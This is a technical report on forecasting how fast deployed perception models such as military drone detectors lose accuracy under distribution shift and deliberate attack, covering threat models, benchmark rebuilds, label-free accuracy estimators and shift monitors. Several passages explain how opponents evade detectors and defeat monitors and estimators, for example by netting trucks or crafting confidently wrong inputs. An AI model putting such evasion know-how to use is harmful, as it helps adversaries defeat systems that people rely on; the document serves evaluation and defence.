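# Forecasting how fast deployed perception models lose accuracy under attack and changing conditions

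## What a forecast of falling accuracy predicts

A perception model is a trained program that labels or locates objects in sensor data, for instance by labeling a patch of a camera image "truck" or a warm spot in a thermal image "drone". Cars, security cameras and military drones use such models. The models are often less accurate in use than their makers measured before delivery, and buyers and planners want to know how much accuracy will fall and how soon. For example, a planner may have to forecast how often a drone's vehicle detector will be right in six months, given that it is right 85% of the time at delivery. By then there may be snow on the roads, the drone may carry a different camera, and the other side may be hanging nets over its trucks.

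### Where the 85% comes from

A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label for it. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training is much the same for both. People mark the right answers on thousands of images. A training algorithm runs the images through the model, computes a penalty for the errors (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little in whichever direction lowers it, many times over. What it drives down is the average loss on $n$ marked images,

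$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $h(x_i)$ the model's output for it and $y_i$ the answer a person marked. Developers hold back part of the collection for testing. For a classifier, the share of these unaltered test images that it labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

A detector has no such single figure, since it can miss an object or put a box where there is none. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured both errors in detectors that look for drones in thermal video. Their miss rate is the share of real drones that got no box, and their false discovery rate is the share of boxes with no drone in them. If our own drone flies over 100 vehicles and its detector returns 90 boxes, 85 of them on vehicles, it has missed 15% of the vehicles, and just under 6% of its boxes are false alarms. A much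 worse detector might return 47 boxes, 40 of them on vehicles. It misses 60% of the vehicles, yet 85% of its boxes are right, so a reported accuracy of 85% could mean the share of vehicles the first detector found or the share of the second detector's boxes that were correct.

The balance between misses and false alarms depends on the confidence threshold below which the system discards a box. Lowering it makes the system find more objects but also raise more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report figures for street scenes. A threshold chosen to keep misses to 20% on clear days led to misses of 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the night rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the system useless to most operators.

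Researchers often lead with mean average precision (mAP) instead of either rate. It averages the share of correct boxes as the threshold moves from strict to lax, and then averages over the classes of object. The result lies between 0 and 1, but an mAP of 0.85 does not mean that the detector is right 85% of the time. mAP works well for ranking detectors, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, it does not show how many objects a system misses at the threshold it actually uses.

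Any measure of a model's performance describes the test images and others like them. Applying it more widely assumes that field data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is rarely true, according to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). This mismatch is called distribution shift. Ordinary testing cannot reveal it because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. When data change over time, a model can score well on held-out data and still fail on later data, as *Drift Happens* (2026) points out.

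Changing the camera can lower a detector's accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Lenhard and colleagues had footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec. On InfraTec images, a detector trained on FLIR images scored an mAP of 0.46, while one trained on InfraTec images scored 0.69. On FLIR images, the detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.614, close to the 0.625 of the one trained on FLIR images. The cameras also had different viewpoints, so the sensor may not account for the whole loss. A planner who knows only that the camera will change cannot tell whether the loss will be large or small.

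### Confidence and accuracy

A planner could skip the forecast and read the detector's confidence scores in six months' time only if the model were calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct, to use the example in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). Developers can calibrate a model on held-back images, but the calibration often stops working once the data shift. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that uncalibrated scores tend to be too high from the start. For radar, Zang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) that average confidence overstates accuracy when the background clutter changes. True labels would reveal the error, but they are rarely available in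 time because it is hard to verify on the spot what an uncooperative target was.

A detector's confidence scores can also stay well calibrated while it finds fewer objects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports on five detectors trained on clear-day street scenes and tested on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection. The confidence scores of one, YOLO11m, differed from its actual rate of correct boxes by about 2 percentage points on clear days and 1.4 at night, but the share of cars it found fell from 76% to 60%. The calibration measure covers only the boxes a detector returns, so it leaves out the cars the detector misses. With DETR, a detector of a different design, the scores of the returned boxes were misleading too, and their gap from the actual rate of correct boxes grew from 44 points to 58.

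### Shift and attack

Adhikarla and colleagues classify deliberate attacks as one of several kinds of distribution shift. This is mathematically reasonable, since a truck under a painted net also differs from the training data, but it hides the difference that matters most for a forecast. An opponent looks for whatever makes a particular detector fail, keeps what works, and can start again after an update, while snow falls the same way whichever detector the drone carries.

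Distribution shift is often seasonal. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) trained a person detector on February images from a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. On the same camera's footage from other months, it scored an mAP of 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August. A straight line through the January and April scores would put August below 0.1. The August footage was older than the training images, so the model's age cannot explain the loss, and the season probably does. Adding images from one week in March raised the April score to 0.66. It also raised the January score to 0.87, which suggests that part of the gain came from doubling a training set of only 100 images.

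Other shifts build up over years. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) uses images from a camera high above an urban intersection. Detectors trained on 2023 images did significantly better on 2023 test images than detectors trained on images from 2019 and 2020. A comparison of two periods can't show whether the street changed steadily or all at once, but new vehicles and road markings usually appear a few at a time.

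A shift can also be abrupt. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues reproduce, the contrast of the whole picture jumped from one frame to the next, apparently because the camera adjusted automatically, and the detector lost a drone that stayed in view. A tester with enough footage can count how often such jumps occur and assume the same rate in future, but footage from before the nets went up can't provide a rate for the nets. The accuracy of the drone's perception model may stay near 85% for five months while the other side tries things out, then drop within days, as fast as word of the successful trick spreads. For this part of the forecast, the planner needs an estimate of the time to countermeasure, the interval between fielding a model and the spread of something that defeats it.

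Attacks and changing conditions also combine. An opponent who notices that the detector performs poorly at night can drive its trucks then, without modifying them.

### What the attacker has to work with

How soon an attacker finds an attack that works depends partly on their access to the model. A threat model states assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the model, from full knowledge (white-box) to little or none (black-box). Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know a model's design but not its parameters.

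An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its weights. For example, if a shop camera runs a freely downloadable detector, a thief with some programming skill can download the same file and compute at home which change to the picture would most reduce the detector's accuracy.

An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, and the attack is easier if the outputs include confidence scores. If an online photo service returns "dog, 0.93", the attacker can alter the photo slightly and see from the new score whether the change helped. A phone that unlocks by face only opens or stays locked, so a stranger can't tell how close an attempt came. Some attacks still work with labels alone. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

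An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without any contact with the target. Someone who wants to get past a neighbour's doorbell camera undetected might buy another brand, work out at home what it fails to detect, and hope that the neighbour's camera misses the same things. It often does, because models trained separately for the same task tend to classify images in similar ways.

The last category is physical change with no access to the system, such as when a driver who has never seen a plate reader's software or output smears mud over a number plate. "Physical" describes the form of the change rather than the attacker's knowledge, so a record of a case should give both. For example, researchers can use white-box access to compute a sticker and then put it on a real road sign.

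People who evade deployed models often use crude methods. NIST describes a man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service. It also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. These evasions relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of computed patterns. The sample leaves out any evasion good enough to fool the detector outright, so it gives little information about the most skilled attackers. But the evasions it includes show that a forecaster cannot rule out attack merely because the model is secret.

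An army facing our drone starts with something like label-only access, since it can watch whether the drone turns towards a truck. Each query is slow, and the army may lose a truck. If the army captures a drone with a readable copy of the model on board, it has white-box access from then on.

### What a usable forecast has to state

A forecast has to state seven things before others can score it. "Accuracy will fall to 70%" is too vague, because its author could count almost any result as correct. The entries here, including the numbers, are only examples.

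| Part | For the drone |
|---|---|
| System | Detector version 3 on the daylight camera, no updates, threshold as at delivery |
| Task | Find military trucks at up to 800 metres |
| Conditions | Daytime, open farmland, no snow |
| Opponent | Has nets and paint and has watched the drone attack; has no copy of the model |
| Date | All flights from 1 to 30 June |
| Accuracy measure | Share of trucks found, together with false alarms per image |
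| Range | 55% to 80% of trucks found, with nine chances in ten that the result lies inside |

The choice of accuracy measure causes the most problems. Plain accuracy misleads when one class dominates, as Li and colleagues point out for medical images. If one aerial picture in fifty contains a vehicle, a program that always returns "no vehicle" is right 98% of the time. Averages over classes can also mislead, by giving rare classes too much influence. Mahin and colleagues report that YOLO11m's mAP fell by 54% at night, but that figure weights cars, buses, trucks and people equally, and the night images contained 2,000 cars, 57 buses and 22 trucks. The fall for cars alone was 22%.

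Accuracy under attack also depends on which images are in the denominator. The documentation of HEART, a software library for testing image models against attack, distinguishes robust accuracy, measured over all images, from "adversarial" accuracy, measured only over images the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier gets 85 of 100 images right and an attack spoils 40 of those, robust accuracy is 45% and adversarial accuracy is 53%. Both figures also depend on attack effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries, so the entry for the opponent must set a limit on that effort.

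A small test set can by itself make the forecast's range wide. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks at night, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 43% for the true rate, even if all 22 were separate vehicles. Uncertainty about the opponent adds to this and can split the forecast into separate outcomes. Suppose the detector would find 80% of trucks without nets and 40% with them, and there is a 50% chance of nets by June. The average is 60%, which neither case would produce. The planner learns more from the two conditional forecasts and the probability of nets.

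### One model's decline and the field's progress

People also forecast the best score that any model will reach on a standard test by a given date. That score cannot fall, because a worse new model does not replace the record. The drone's detector, however, stays as it was at delivery while its surroundings and opponents change. The record can therefore rise in the same year that the drone's detector loses accuracy, and a better detector helps the planner only if someone installs it.

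Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, connect the two in a ratio. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained on data from time $t$. They divide it by the accuracy of a model trained on data from $\tau$ itself:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}.$$

The ratio is the old model's accuracy on later data divided by a new model's accuracy on the same data. If both do equally badly, the ratio stays near 1 and the data have become harder, so retraining will not help much. If only the old model does badly, it is out of date. For models that classify satellite images by land use, the ratio stayed above 0.6 for an average of 5.1 years. That threshold is lenient, because an old model would still pass with 51% accuracy where a new one reached 85%. A buyer who required a ratio of 0.9 could not expect close to five years from these data.

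Newer designs may also matter less than benchmark records suggest. On one set of thermal drone footage, Lenhard and colleagues found that mAP ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across seven models from two YOLO generations, but from 0.13 to 0.75 when they changed the training data for a single model. If that carries over to vehicles, the planner could predict next winter's accuracy better from a list of the places, cameras and seasons in the training images than from the year the detector was designed.

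## Image classifiers tested on new and later pictures

Researchers have measured distribution shift most thoroughly on image classifiers, which are easier to score than detectors. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". Developers train on one part of it and report accuracy on 50,000 other photographs, with labels that date from 2012. A classifier that got 83% of these right scored about 11 points lower on new photographs of the same classes. This was a much easier case to forecast than the drone planner's, since there was no snow, no new camera and no opponent.

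### A test set rebuilt from its recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs the way the ImageNet team had. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and kept to uploads from about the same years so that newer cars and phones would not affect the results. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected every one that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who selected it, called its selection frequency, roughly measures how clearly the picture shows the labeled object.

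The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the researchers had selection frequencies for both old and new pictures. For each class they drew ten new pictures with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. For example, if half of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did five of the ten new ones. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

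Every classifier did worse on it. These are four of the 65 or so models in the comparison, from the best to a famous early one:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With 10,000 pictures, the luck of the draw can move a score by about one point either way, so chance does not explain the losses. Recht and colleagues put them at roughly five years of progress in the field. Yet the models kept almost the same order, and a simple formula gives the new accuracy from the old one, both in percent:

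$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures should therefore get about 68.6% on the new ones. The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The latest models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning on the same 50,000 pictures had fitted models to the quirks of those pictures. If it had, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. The same pattern appeared on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much older kind of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Tuning could still have caused a loss that hit every model equally, since such a loss would not show up in the slope.

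### How the choice of pictures moves the score

Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One included only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and models lost 3.2 points on it on average. The other included the ten most often selected pictures in each class, and models gained 2.1 points over their original scores. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets depending on how clear the pictures were, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the dominant design of the time) that came after AlexNet. A contractor could gain as much on an acceptance test by choosing clear footage, even if every label were correct.

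In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the matching used to build ImageNetV2 was also flawed. The share of ten workers who select a picture is only a rough measure of how clear it is. The original test pictures had already been filtered for clarity, unlike the Flickr candidates, so a Flickr candidate selected by nine workers in ten is more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a middling picture that scored high by chance. Matching pictures by score therefore lets in Flickr pictures that are harder to classify than the ImageNet pictures they stand in for.

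In a simplified model of the process, the rebuilt set mixes the pictures the researchers wanted with pictures from the unfiltered pool. The share of wanted pictures is $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of workers per picture and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

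So most of the best-known accuracy loss in the field probably came from a small difference in the pictures that Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent and could not see in their own data. A test team that picks "comparable" footage for a drone has less control over that footage than Recht and colleagues had over their pictures.

### What newer models lose

Models from 2025 and 2026 lose less accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders, which are networks trained on huge collections of images to turn a picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier trained on ImageNet then predicts the label from those numbers. The paper reports that the DINOv3 encoder scored 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on the new pictures in ImageNetV2. Perception Encoder scored 89.3% and 81.6%, and SigLIP 2 scored 89.1% and 81.6%. The losses are 7 to 8 points. The 2019 formula predicts ImageNetV2 scores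 about three points too low for all three encoders.

Other models, called zero-shot classifiers, can label pictures without any training on ImageNet's labels. They learn from pictures with captions, then choose the class name that best fits a picture. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such encoders, which lost 5.7 to 6.7 points on the new pictures. One of them scored 82.9% on ImageNet, the same as PNASNet in 2019, but 76.2% on the new pictures, compared with PNASNet's 72.2%. Two models with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ by four points after even a mild shift, depending on how they were trained.

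Labelling errors now make the comparison less clear. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 test pictures and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. With the corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. The published counts imply that EVA-02 gave the original wrong label on at least roughly a third of the pictures that had one. It had presumably learned the labellers' habits as well as the objects, and its clean accuracy under the original labels counted those matching errors as correct.

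Volkov and colleagues looked at ImageNetV2 pictures on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. They found many more of these than in the relabelled ImageNet, and from this they estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures are mislabelled. Some of these labels may be incomplete rather than wrong, because the new ImageNet labels accept any object in the picture and ImageNetV2 accepts just one. Either way, the errors in each test set are similar in size to the remaining gap, so nobody can say how much of a six-point loss is real.

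### Accuracy on the line

A planner who has tested older detectors under new conditions may want to predict how an untested one will do there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked when such predictions work, using more than 3,000 trained models and a range of shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a single straight line, whether the models used old or new methods, were large or small, or were only halfway through training.

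The line is straightest on rescaled axes. A percentage scale squeezes differences together near the top: going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% changes little. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the curve below it. On this probit scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line then has the form

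$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v.$$

For example, suppose somebody had tested only AlexNet and PNASNet on both the original ImageNet pictures and ImageNetV2. On the probit scale, AlexNet's 56.5% and 44.0% become 0.164 and −0.151, and PNASNet's 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has a slope $u$ of 0.94 and an intercept $v$ of −0.305. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original pictures, or 0.782 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.94 and subtracting 0.305 gives 0.431, which converts back to 66.7%. Its actual score was 67.0%. For the three encoders of 2025, the same line predicts 79.4% to 80.6%, one or two points below their actual scores. Much of the 2019 formula's three-point error came from fitting a line to plain percentages and extending it beyond the fitted range.

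Recht and colleagues suggested a reason for the straight line. Give each picture a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and let the model's chance of labelling the picture correctly be $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy on the set works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

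On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. This assumes that the same pictures are hard for every model. The authors offered this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The line fits some shifts better than others. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

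| Familiar data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

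The satellite result is encouraging for planners because it uses real images taken years apart. But each shift has its own line relating accuracy on the original images to accuracy on the shifted ones. To fit that line, someone must label shifted images and test several models on them, so planners can't use this method to forecast accuracy against camouflage nets that an adversary hasn't yet deployed.

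### Where the line fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found the widest scatter in a medical task, detecting tumours in images of tissue. The shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stains and scans tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one, so clean accuracy could not have helped a buyer choose among them.

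Random pixel noise also weakened the fit. When the researchers instead used noise with the same statistical pattern as the pictures, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Plain noise probably disturbs details that some models depend on and others ignore, so no single scale of difficulty would fit them all.

Training on other data can also move a model off the line, and can even turn the relation round. The figures come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which reports tests of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, before and after further training on ImageNet:

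| Test pictures | CLIP as released | After training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers | 50.1% | 36.6% |

The extra training raised accuracy on ImageNet and its near copy, but lowered it by 12 to 14 points on pictures less like ImageNet. It also brought the model back to the old line. The 2019 formula underestimates the accuracy of CLIP as released by six points, but is off by less than one point for the retrained version. A supplier who trains a general model on footage from one proving ground may raise its acceptance test score while lowering its accuracy elsewhere. American military target-recognition systems have also failed outside the conditions they were trained for.

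Clean accuracy does not help predict accuracy under deliberate attack. *The Geometry of Robustness* includes four versions of CLIP that score between 68% and 83% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, and all four scored 0% under its attack. Miller and colleagues use a theoretical model, in which a shift moves the data in some direction, to explain why attacks differ from ordinary shifts. Because a picture has thousands of dimensions, a random direction rarely matches the one in which a particular classifier is weak. All classifiers therefore lose accuracy in much the same way, and the deviation from the line relating clean to shifted accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose the harmful direction, so models with equal clean accuracy may have very different accuracy under attack.

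Protecting a model against attack also does not make it more robust to ordinary shift. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small pixel changes, and its accuracy on the new pictures was almost exactly what would be expected of an unprotected model with the same accuracy on the original test set.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Pictures from the field are plentiful but few have labels, so several methods are meant to estimate accuracy from the pictures alone. The crudest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which is too high when the model is overconfident, as were the radar detectors that Zang and colleagues studied.

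Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled test pictures once, to set a threshold:

1. Run the model on labelled test pictures that it did not see in training, and count its errors. Say it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 10%.
2. Sort the 1,000 pictures by confidence and set the threshold so that 10% of them, the 100 least confident, fall below it. Say this happens at 0.64.
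3. Run the model on unlabelled pictures from the field and count how many fall below 0.64. Say 220 of 1,000 do, or 22%.
4. Read this share as the new error rate. The predicted accuracy is 78%.

The model gets some low-confidence pictures right and some high-confidence ones wrong, so the 220 pictures need not be its actual errors. The method assumes only that these two groups are equal in number in the field, as they were in the test. In experiments with artificial corruptions, rebuilt test sets and new subgroups within familiar classes, Garg and colleagues found the estimates two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

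Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared models with each other instead. Two models agree on a picture if they give it the same label, so measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct label. They found that whenever accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line, so a line fitted to agreement can be used to estimate accuracy.

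Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of test pictures and 80% of field pictures, and another pair on 80% and 68%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.25. Applying the same line to accuracy gives an estimate of about 74% in the field for a model with 85% clean accuracy. In practice one would fit the line to many pairs. The method's estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods, even on some shifts where accuracy did not follow a line. The method needs several different networks trained for the same task, which a buyer who receives one sealed detector does not have.

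### Why no estimator works for every shift

Any method that estimates accuracy from pictures alone must give the same estimate whenever the pictures are the same. For example, a fifth of the drone's footage might show truck shapes under nets, which the detector is right to mark only if they are trucks and not plywood. The footage and the confidence scores are identical in both cases, so any estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

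Garg and colleagues proved more generally that estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for those data. With a perfect accuracy estimator, someone could take a group of similar pictures, change the model's answer for the group from "decoy" to "truck", and see whether the estimate rose. If it did, "truck" was the better answer. Repeating this for every group would label the whole collection without anyone looking at the pictures. An estimator can therefore work only if it assumes something about the shift, for example that the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

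An attacker would want to break that assumption. Garg and colleagues and Baek and colleagues tested their methods on natural and artificial shifts but not on deliberate attacks, against which both methods would probably do badly. An attacker with white-box access can search for changes that make a model wrong but very confident. The altered pictures would then stay above the threshold, and the predicted accuracy would hardly change while the real accuracy collapsed. Agreement between models becomes unreliable if an attack transfers between them, because they may then give the same wrong label.

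A guarantee is possible if one gives up on an estimate. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, make a small random change to every picture before the model sees it, for instance a shift in colour. Since the model's answers already average over many nearby versions of a picture, a further small change can do only limited damage. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the random change and $\epsilon$ the average size of the change that nature or an opponent makes to the pictures. When the random changes follow a bell curve, accuracy can fall by at most

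$$\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. For an outside change a tenth the size of the random one, the greatest possible loss is 4 points. At half the size it is 20 points, and at equal size 38. A model with 85% accuracy would keep at least 65% in the middle case.

The bound holds for both natural and deliberate changes, however an opponent distributes them across the pictures. But it covers only the kind of change that the random ones imitate, and someone has to specify in advance how large $\epsilon$ will be. Kumar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation and with small changes to the pixels. A net over a truck alters far more of the picture, and the formula guarantees almost nothing for a change that large. Larger random changes would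 extend the guarantee but would also make the pictures harder for the model to classify.

### Accuracy by date

Most of these tests compare one collection of pictures with another and do not track accuracy over time. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time* to do this, using five dated collections that include news headlines, hospital records and satellite images. Models train on data from before a cut-off date and are then tested on held-back data from the same period and on later data. Performance was about 20% lower on the later data, on average across the five collections.

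With ordinary training, models that identified the use of buildings or land from satellite images were about 58% accurate on images from before the cut-off and about 54% accurate on later ones. The worst later year matters as much as the average, since accuracy fell to 46% that year, a drop three times as large. Accuracy fell more, from about 98% to about 80%, when models had to tell men from women in American school yearbook portraits, probably because hair and clothes change faster than buildings and land use. A planner therefore can't apply the yearly rate of decline from one task to another.

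These figures do not show whether the old model had become outdated or the later images were harder. Iovine and colleagues' ratio would distinguish between the two.

Malware researchers have a measure that sums up a whole period. Programs that detect malicious software face opponents who keep changing their code, and accuracy measured in the month of release says little about the following year. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, therefore divide the test period into $N$ equal slots, measure performance $f(k)$ in each slot $k$, and take the area under the resulting curve:

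$$\text{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

This measure, area under time, lies between 0 and 1, and a detector that never got worse would score the same as on its first day. *TESSERACT* also requires that all training data be older than all test data. Many earlier studies had shuffled the dates, which let detectors train on malware newer than the samples they were tested on.

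Area under time is useful for comparing two products over the same period, but it hides when the loss came. Take two drone detectors, measured once a month:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Area under time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 85% | 79% | 73% | 67% | 61% | 55% | 0.70 |
| Detector B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.70 |

A planner can anticipate A's decline and schedule an update, but B looks perfect for three months and then loses 30 points at once. Both have the same score, so a forecast needs the monthly figures as well.

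### Noticing a shift as it happens

Even if nobody can forecast when a model will suddenly lose accuracy, a monitor on the drone might detect the loss. That would also help developers decide when to retrain the model, as developers in Ukraine do during the war. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three free software tools for this kind of monitoring. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial pictures and tested them on two others gathered by different teams, using only the classes that the collections share.

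| Model | First collection | UC Merced collection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The three models were within 0.6 points of each other on familiar pictures and 7 points apart on the new ones. When clean accuracy is this close to 100%, a small error in measuring it becomes a large error in any prediction based on it. The models lost less on the other new collection, between 4.6 and 9.3 points. The collections differ in place, camera and much else, and the study does not separate these causes or measure the effect of age.

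One kind of monitor compares a window of 16, 32 or 64 new pictures with a stored reference set. It collects the numbers that the classifier computes just before choosing a label, and runs a statistical test of whether the new pictures could come from the same source as the reference set. Larger windows generally made detection more reliable. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift in most windows of 16 pictures, while a test based on the Hellinger distance failed to detect it in most small windows. The ranking of the tests changed with the classifier and the collection of pictures, so a buyer cannot assume that the best test in a table suits the drone.

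The other kind judges each picture separately. It is fast, with most methods taking less than a millisecond per picture, but much weaker. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the best method rated the unfamiliar one as stranger 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the threshold was set to recognise 95% of one type of picture, every method wrongly assigned at least 83% of the other type to it, an error rate that would soon lead an operator to switch the alarm off.

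Almansour and Tonguz left the time a window takes to fill out of their measurements because it depends on how fast pictures arrive. At one picture per second, a window of 64 takes just over a minute to fill. Pictures taken a second apart also look much alike, so 64 of them carry less information than 64 unrelated pictures. A window from a single field may also differ from the reference set even when the model has lost no accuracy.

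This kind of monitor measures change across all the pictures, but an opponent changes only a small share of them. If trucks appear in one frame in fifty and the opponent covers them all with nets, the other 49 frames look the same as before. The monitor may trigger no alarm while the detector misses every truck, then trigger one at the first snowfall because snow changes most of the frames.

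## Published defences against attack and how long they lasted

In just over a decade, researchers have published hundreds of defences meant to stop attacks on image classifiers from working, whereas a monitor can at best report that a model has begun to fail. Outsiders found, often within months, that most of the defences they examined closely gave little or no protection. This literature is the closest thing in print to a record of how long a model's protection lasts against skilled attackers. But these attackers were academics who usually had far more access to the model than the army facing our drone would have.

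### The attack as an optimisation

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. If $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the list of changes to its colour values, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i.$$

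Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to each value so that people do not notice it. For small colour pictures, researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

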